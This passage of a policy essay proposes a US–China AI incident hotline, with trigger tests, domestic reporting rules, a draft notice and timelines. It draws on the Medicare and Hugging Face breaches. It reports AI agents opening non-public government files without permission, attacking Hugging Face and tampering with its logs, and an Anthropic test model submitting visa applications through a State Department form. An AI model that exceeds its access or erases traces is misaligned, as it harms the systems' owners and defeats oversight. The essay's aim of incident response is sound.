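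Another objection is that more talks may suit Beijing even if they don't reduce risk. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist at Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University, who thinks China's goal in the summits was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking." A dialogue with several subgroups could serve that purpose well. A channel is harder to use for delay, because the other side would notice within hours if nobody acknowledged a message.

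Americans might also worry that they would disclose more than they received. The best-known recent incidents, including the break-ins at Hugging Face and an Australian government health portal, involved agents from OpenAI, an American company, so the United States might send most of the messages at first. It also sent more notifications than it received under New START, and stayed in the treaty. An early warning about an American agent would protect the United States too, because China would be less likely to mistake the break-in for a government attack. Christopher LaRoche supports a hotline for this reason in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He writes that it is currently unclear how either government would assure the other that such a break-in was not deliberate.

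Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasts would depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information. The NRRCs' confidentiality rule did not keep the 2016 exchange out of the press. AI companies would have another reason for concern, because a detailed incident report might show a country with competing companies how a model works.

Those who favor starting anyway have modest goals. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the most realistic goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November either, but thinks a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Elmgren and Koh stress that a voluntary channel would cost little to set up but will take time to build,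 so they want the two governments to begin before a crisis. Lawfare has published a similar argument that governments also need ways to respond to incidents because prevention will sometimes fail.

A modest arrangement may also be worth putting in writing. According to NDTV, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem while they were in charge. Trump has two years left in office, and the next president may not have the same rapport with Xi. The 1987 agreement outlasted the Reagan administration and the Soviet Union.

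The experience of the NRRCs supports the doubters' preference for a narrow subject, since the two governments could agree on launch notices but not on joint planning for nuclear terrorism. It does not support leaving every message to the sender's discretion, because the centers had firm rules within that subject about what each government had to report and when. A technical exchange without such rules might be easier to negotiate, but its duty officers might have only test messages to send for months.

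## What would trigger an AI notification and what it would say

Under the 1988 launch agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had to announce every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, however harmless. A launch happens at a known time, the government that owns the missile has planned it, and the other side's satellites can usually see it. The officer who sends the notice does not have to judge how serious the event is.

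AI incidents are much harder to define. Nobody schedules them, a private company usually owns the system, and weeks may pass before anyone notices them. The same break-in could be an accident, a crime or a state attack, depending on who was behind it. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, asks in The Straits Times whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash. The two governments have not published an answer.

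### Competing definitions of an incident

Elmgren and Koh, of the think tank IAPS, define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused. The event must also endanger life or property "in a way that requires an urgent large-scale response." This excludes gradual problems, such as a slow decline in a model's performance. It would cover criminals stealing an advanced model and spreading it around the world. The two governments would use other channels for attacks that clearly came from a state.

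Elmgren and Koh propose a three-tier framework for when to use the channel and how it should work in each case. They draw on a distinction between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. The forum's slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (NIST, 2026), define information sharing as a continuing exchange of safety knowledge and incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority. A US–China channel could share information routinely and reserve formal notices for warnings.

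The experts who spoke to VOA suggested simpler tests. Paul Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson separates accidents and unexpected behavior during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

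*Incident reporting* proposes a US–China reporting system. Each government would have 48 hours to report any incident that killed or seriously harmed more than one person, cost more than $200,000, or seriously disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour.

Triolo's trigger is the closest to the launch agreement, because it depends on what the AI system did rather than how much harm followed. A duty officer could apply it on the first day, but it would also catch trivial break-ins. A test based on harm filters those out, but someone has to estimate the harm first, and a reliable figure for economic losses can easily take longer than 48 hours. Whether an incident needs a large-scale response is just as hard to tell early on. According to *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, existing severity scales also lack adequate categories for manipulation and psychological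 harm.

Sisson's distinction is more useful for deciding what a message should say than for deciding whether to send it. After an accident, the sender mainly wants the other side to believe that it was an accident. After an attack by criminals, both governments may want help finding the attackers. But officials often cannot tell at first whether an event was an accident or an attack, so a government that waited to find out would send its warning late.

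Military systems need their own trigger. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagines an American autonomous weapon that malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The US military would want to tell Chinese forces that the weapon's behavior was unintended. Neither Triolo's trigger nor Chan's would require a message, because nobody has broken into a computer or been hurt yet.

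### From the developer to the recipient

Before a warning can reach Beijing, an American developer has to detect the incident and report it to the US government. Officials then decide whether it meets the threshold, and if it does, the center sends the notification. The duty officer in Beijing has to get it to someone who can act. A Chinese warning would go through the same steps to reach Washington.

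Developers can completely fail to detect an incident. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* notes that some state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, and that only intelligence agencies and investigative journalists found them.

Triolo thinks both countries need domestic reporting rules before they can agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The US federal government announced a general reporting requirement only on October 9, 2026. Curi, Caputo and Fried reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026) that the requirement followed Anthropic's disclosure of incidents involving government systems. One of the company's test models had submitted visa applications through a public State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic told the department on October 8.

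The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then declared that all AI companies had a national security obligation to notify the government and fix the problem. "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," it warned, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) notes that the force's statement did not specify any penalties or means of enforcement, and the article's summary mentions no deadline. The force must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026), so the details may become clearer in February 2027.

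Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) points out that there is no comprehensive federal AI law behind the mandate. States have filled part of the gap. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Under both laws, developers send the reports to state offices, which would have to pass them on before Washington could warn Beijing.

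Congress could close that gap. A House bill from June would make developers report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes a bill drafted by Anthropic, under which developers would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department and outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues consider it unclear what the party will do about AI (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

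China's deadlines are much shorter, but they come from general cybersecurity rules. Under national measures in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a serious incident, and most other network operators have four hours to tell the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. These duties fall on whoever runs the affected network, so a Chinese hospital would have to report a break-in, but a Chinese AI company whose agent broke into an American hospital might not.

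Elmgren and Koh consider incident reporting underdeveloped in both countries, but they would still start on the channel now. That is reasonable, though opening a channel before domestic reporting rules work has a drawback. Suppose Beijing asked about a break-in and Washington truthfully replied that it knew of none. If a company disclosed one a month later, the reply would look like a lie.

### If the Medicare portal had been Chinese

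In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI told Information Age that the files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor.

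Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the breach happened on June 18 and the company gave notice on September 10. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) puts that gap at 84 days. It was already June 19 in Australia when the agent opened the files, so the gap is about 83 days if both dates use Australian time.

The middle column below is based on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released. The last column is a hypothetical in which the portal was Chinese and a staffed AI channel existed.

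| Australian date, 2026 | What happened | What a channel could have done |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent opens the files, and nobody raises an alarm | Nothing, because neither government knew |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past activity | Carried a first warning that week, if OpenAI had told Washington |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | Delivered the warning to an officer on duty |
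| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Staff find the email in a daily sweep | Saved almost 36 hours |
| September 15 | Staff confirm the weakness, tell the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline | Passed technical questions to OpenAI, though Beijing would still have had to check the claim |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | Reached leaders and specialists on the first day, under a rule agreed in advance |

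OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach, which was the longest delay. It then took at least 29 days to send its email, and the news took another nine to reach the prime minister's office. A channel alone could have shortened only the nine days inside the government. A rule requiring OpenAI to report promptly to Washington could have removed most of the 29 days, but neither the rule nor the channel would have helped OpenAI notice the breach sooner.

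According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had meant to finish investigating before reporting fully to the Australian agencies, and admitted that it should have shared its early findings. A channel would need to allow incomplete first notices, as START's accident format did. OpenAI later set targets of six business days for disclosing incidents that are ready to publish and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. These targets are for public disclosure, and under them Beijing would still wait more than a week for news that OpenAI already had.

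Services Australia had a 24-hour cybersecurity center, but OpenAI emailed its report to an inbox that staff checked once a day. In The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, Assistant Minister Andrew Charlton says such reports should be prompt, complete and sent to the right address. A standing channel would especially help with the address, because the two governments would agree on one in advance.

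Australian ministers had little reason to suspect an attack because the United States is an ally. Chinese officials would have less reason to accept that such a breach was minor and accidental. If they had found traces of the agent in late June, they would have seen an unexplained break-in to a government health system by an American program. They could have asked about it through the channel, but Washington would have had no answer until OpenAI searched its records, and OpenAI began its broad review only after the Hugging Face breach in July.

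### When the victim notices first

At Hugging Face, discovery took days instead of weeks. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

If Hugging Face had been Chinese, the Chinese government would have known about the attack for at least four days before the US government could explain it. This delay would be dangerous because Chinese officials would be deciding how to respond while the most obvious suspect was a hostile government. The delay in the Medicare case was far longer, but Australian officials weren't wondering who had attacked them.

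An AI channel therefore needs to let the victim ask questions as well as let the developer's government send warnings. The 2013 US–Russian cyber measures allowed such inquiries but set no deadline for a reply. A better rule would require, say, an acknowledgment within an hour and a first answer within a day, even if only to report that the search was continuing. The American center would also need a current list of contacts at each major AI company. If Beijing had sent times and network addresses on July 16, OpenAI might have traced its agents before July 20.

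### Testing the triggers on both cases

The proposed triggers give different results for these two break-ins. The table supposes that both victims had been Chinese.

| Proposed trigger | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access by an agent (Triolo) | Met | Met |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Not met | Depends on the cost of the breach |
| Danger that needs an urgent large-scale response (IAPS) | Not met | Arguable |
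| The numerical limits in *Incident reporting* | Probably not met | Depends on the cost of the breach |

Only Triolo's trigger clearly covers both. The 48-hour limit in *Incident reporting* would also have failed in the Medicare case, even if the harm had been greater, because it runs from the incident and would have expired more than seven weeks before OpenAI recorded what had happened. A deadline should start when the developer or its government learns of the incident.

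Triolo's trigger is too broad for urgent messages. One solution is to require immediate notice when an AI system from one country has entered a government network or critical infrastructure in the other, or when an unauthorized intrusion is still under way. Lesser break-ins could go into a regular summary. The Medicare breach would have required immediate notice because the portal belonged to a government. The Hugging Face attack would have required it while the agents were still active, but OpenAI did not identify them until the attack was over. The rule should therefore also cover past attacks that the other government is still investigating.

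The two governments would have to list the protected networks by general category, such as hospitals, power grids and payment systems, because neither would give the other a detailed inventory of its critical systems.

### A draft notification

Elmgren and Koh suggest building a standard template from existing work, including the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and an AI harm framework from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These would help categorize systems and harms. A warning also needs fields for who should act and when the next message will come.

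The following draft notification supposes that Washington warned Beijing about the hypothetical Chinese portal the day after OpenAI recorded the incident. It uses what OpenAI told Australia in September, some of which the company may not have known in August.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and type | 26-0007, first notice |
| Time sent | August 13, 2026, 14:00 UTC |
| Event | An AI agent opened non-public files on a government statistics portal without permission |
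| Time of event | June 18, 2026, between 18:00 and 19:00 UTC |
| Time of discovery | By August 12, 2026 |
| AI system | Internal OpenAI research agent, not available to the public |
| Current activity | No evidence of continuing access |
| Known effects | The agent read internal files and created one small test file; no evidence that it reached patient records |
| Still unknown | Whether the agent entered other Chinese systems |
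| Government involvement | No US government agency ordered or directed the activity |
| Evidence | OpenAI can give the portal's operator exact times and network addresses |
| Action requested | Acknowledge receipt, alert the operator and preserve the portal's logs |
| Technical contact | Specialist on call, through the US center |
| Next update | Within 72 hours, even if there is nothing new |

Most of these entries are facts that a watch officer could copy from a company's report. Times are in UTC because a breach dated differently in two countries can easily look like two breaches. The sequence number lets the recipient notice a missing message, as under New START.

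The line on government involvement matters most for preventing escalation, and it is the hardest to write. The State Department would have to ask the intelligence agencies and the military before filling it in, and they might be slow or unwilling to answer. The form should therefore let the sender enter "not yet established" and update it later, because a false denial would make the recipient doubt every later notification.

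The victim's government could use the same form to make an inquiry. It would fill in the time, the affected system and the evidence, and leave the lines about the AI system and government involvement for the other side to complete.

### Secrets, disbelief and cover stories

A notification might reveal too much. If an American agent found a way into a Chinese network, US intelligence agencies might prefer to keep the weakness secret so they can exploit it. The vulnerable software might also run on American networks, so a detailed warning could show Chinese hackers where to look before anyone had fixed the problem.

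The sender can reduce this risk by leaving the method out of the first notice. OpenAI's email to Australia briefly summarized the weakness and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. A government could give even less at first and send the technical details to the network's operator once the software's maker had a fix ready. But an operator who does not know the method may have to take the whole system offline, which may be acceptable for a statistics portal but not for a hospital.

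The recipient of a notification also has information to protect. Services Australia's head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI not to make anything about the breach public unless both sides agreed. A confidentiality rule could reassure both governments, although the NRRCs' rule did not prevent the leak in 2016.

Another objection is that the recipient may not believe the message. Reuters reported that on November 20, the day after the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American technological lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese AI models used in cyberattacks. A Chinese message about an accidental break-in would reach a government whose senior officials already associate Chinese AI with cyberattacks.

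Evidence that the recipient can check would help more than assurances. Services Australia compared OpenAI's claims with its own logs to make sure that the agent had done only what the company reported. Beijing could do the same if the notification listed exact times and network addresses. This check is weaker if the agents have tampered with the logs, as they did at Hugging Face. It also can't show whether a government ordered the activity, so Beijing would have to judge that from other evidence, such as whether the target was of any use to American intelligence and whether the activity stopped after the warning.

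The most serious danger is that a government could attack deliberately and then use the channel to call it an accident. The recipient might delay its response while waiting for details, giving the attacker more time. Sisson's distinction between accidents and attacks would not prevent this, because the sender would choose how to classify the event.

However, a government that falsely reported an attack as an accident would have to admit that it came from its own territory, when it could otherwise have stayed silent and left investigators to guess. It would also have to supply evidence that might expose the lie, and it could not keep using the same excuse. A government that wants to hide an attack therefore usually has better options than sending a notification. The two governments should still agree that a notification never obliges the recipient to delay its defense. Beijing could then block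 the agent's traffic and shut down affected systems at once, while waiting for more information before it retaliated.

### Traffic without a treaty

Real incidents would generate few notices for an AI center to handle. In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed six new security incidents abroad. Even if American and Chinese companies together produced ten batches of that size a year, and every incident affected the other country, the channel would carry 60 notices a year, compared with about 2,000 under New START. Most AI incidents would not involve both countries, so the true number could be far lower.

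Tests of the line would be the easiest substitute, but as at the NRRCs, they would give only the operators any practice.

Monthly exercises would test the rest of the chain. One center could send an imaginary incident, clearly marked as an exercise, and both governments could measure how long it took to reach a technical expert and a senior official. They could hold some exercises at night or on a holiday, when the Chinese government has been hard to reach before. An exercise modeled on the Medicare breach would quickly show whether a warning was sitting in the wrong inbox. Good results would show only that the governments can respond promptly, since they may still stay silent in a dispute.

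Exchanges on testing methods would give the technical staff something substantive to discuss. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends frequent contact between specialists in key agencies, who would share research and plans for assessing the risks of AI models without bargaining over concessions. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019 and issued three research reports on terminology, according to CISS. Officials could start from those terms when they define an incident. These exchanges would help experts understand an unusual warning, but they would take place mostly in meetings and give the overnight staff little to do.

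Regular summaries are the best replacement for treaty traffic because they would send real information through the whole chain. Each month, both governments could report the number and kinds of incidents their companies had disclosed, even if there were none, and any changes to contacts or rules. Summaries could also reveal patterns that no single notice would show, such as the same failure in several companies' models. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* points out that finding such patterns requires shared definitions and data from many developers. The new American reporting mandate could supply the US data if companies comply.

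Monthly summaries from each government would create very little traffic. Weekly reports would give the staff more practice, but officials with nothing new to report would soon start resubmitting the same form without checking it. Monthly summaries and exercises, with corrections and follow-up questions in between, would probably be enough to keep a small staff in practice.

Advance notices would come closest to the nuclear model. Ruhl proposes that the United States and China notify each other before major AI training runs and the deployment of new military AI systems, much as the 1971 accidents agreement required advance notice of some missile launches. When he wrote in 2024, an executive order required American companies to report large training runs to their own government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Both governments would also worry that the notices would reveal how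 far their leading companies had progressed. In May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Wadhwani AI Center told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI.

A narrower kind of advance notice might be more acceptable. The Hugging Face breach began during a planned safety exercise. A government could announce that one of its companies would run a large test of hacking agents between certain dates, without naming the model or disclosing its performance. Like a launch notice, this would explain an activity that the other side might mistake for an attack. The company would have to tell its government first, and the rule would have to cover only the few riskiest tests, since OpenAI's review alone spanned billions of training and evaluation runs.
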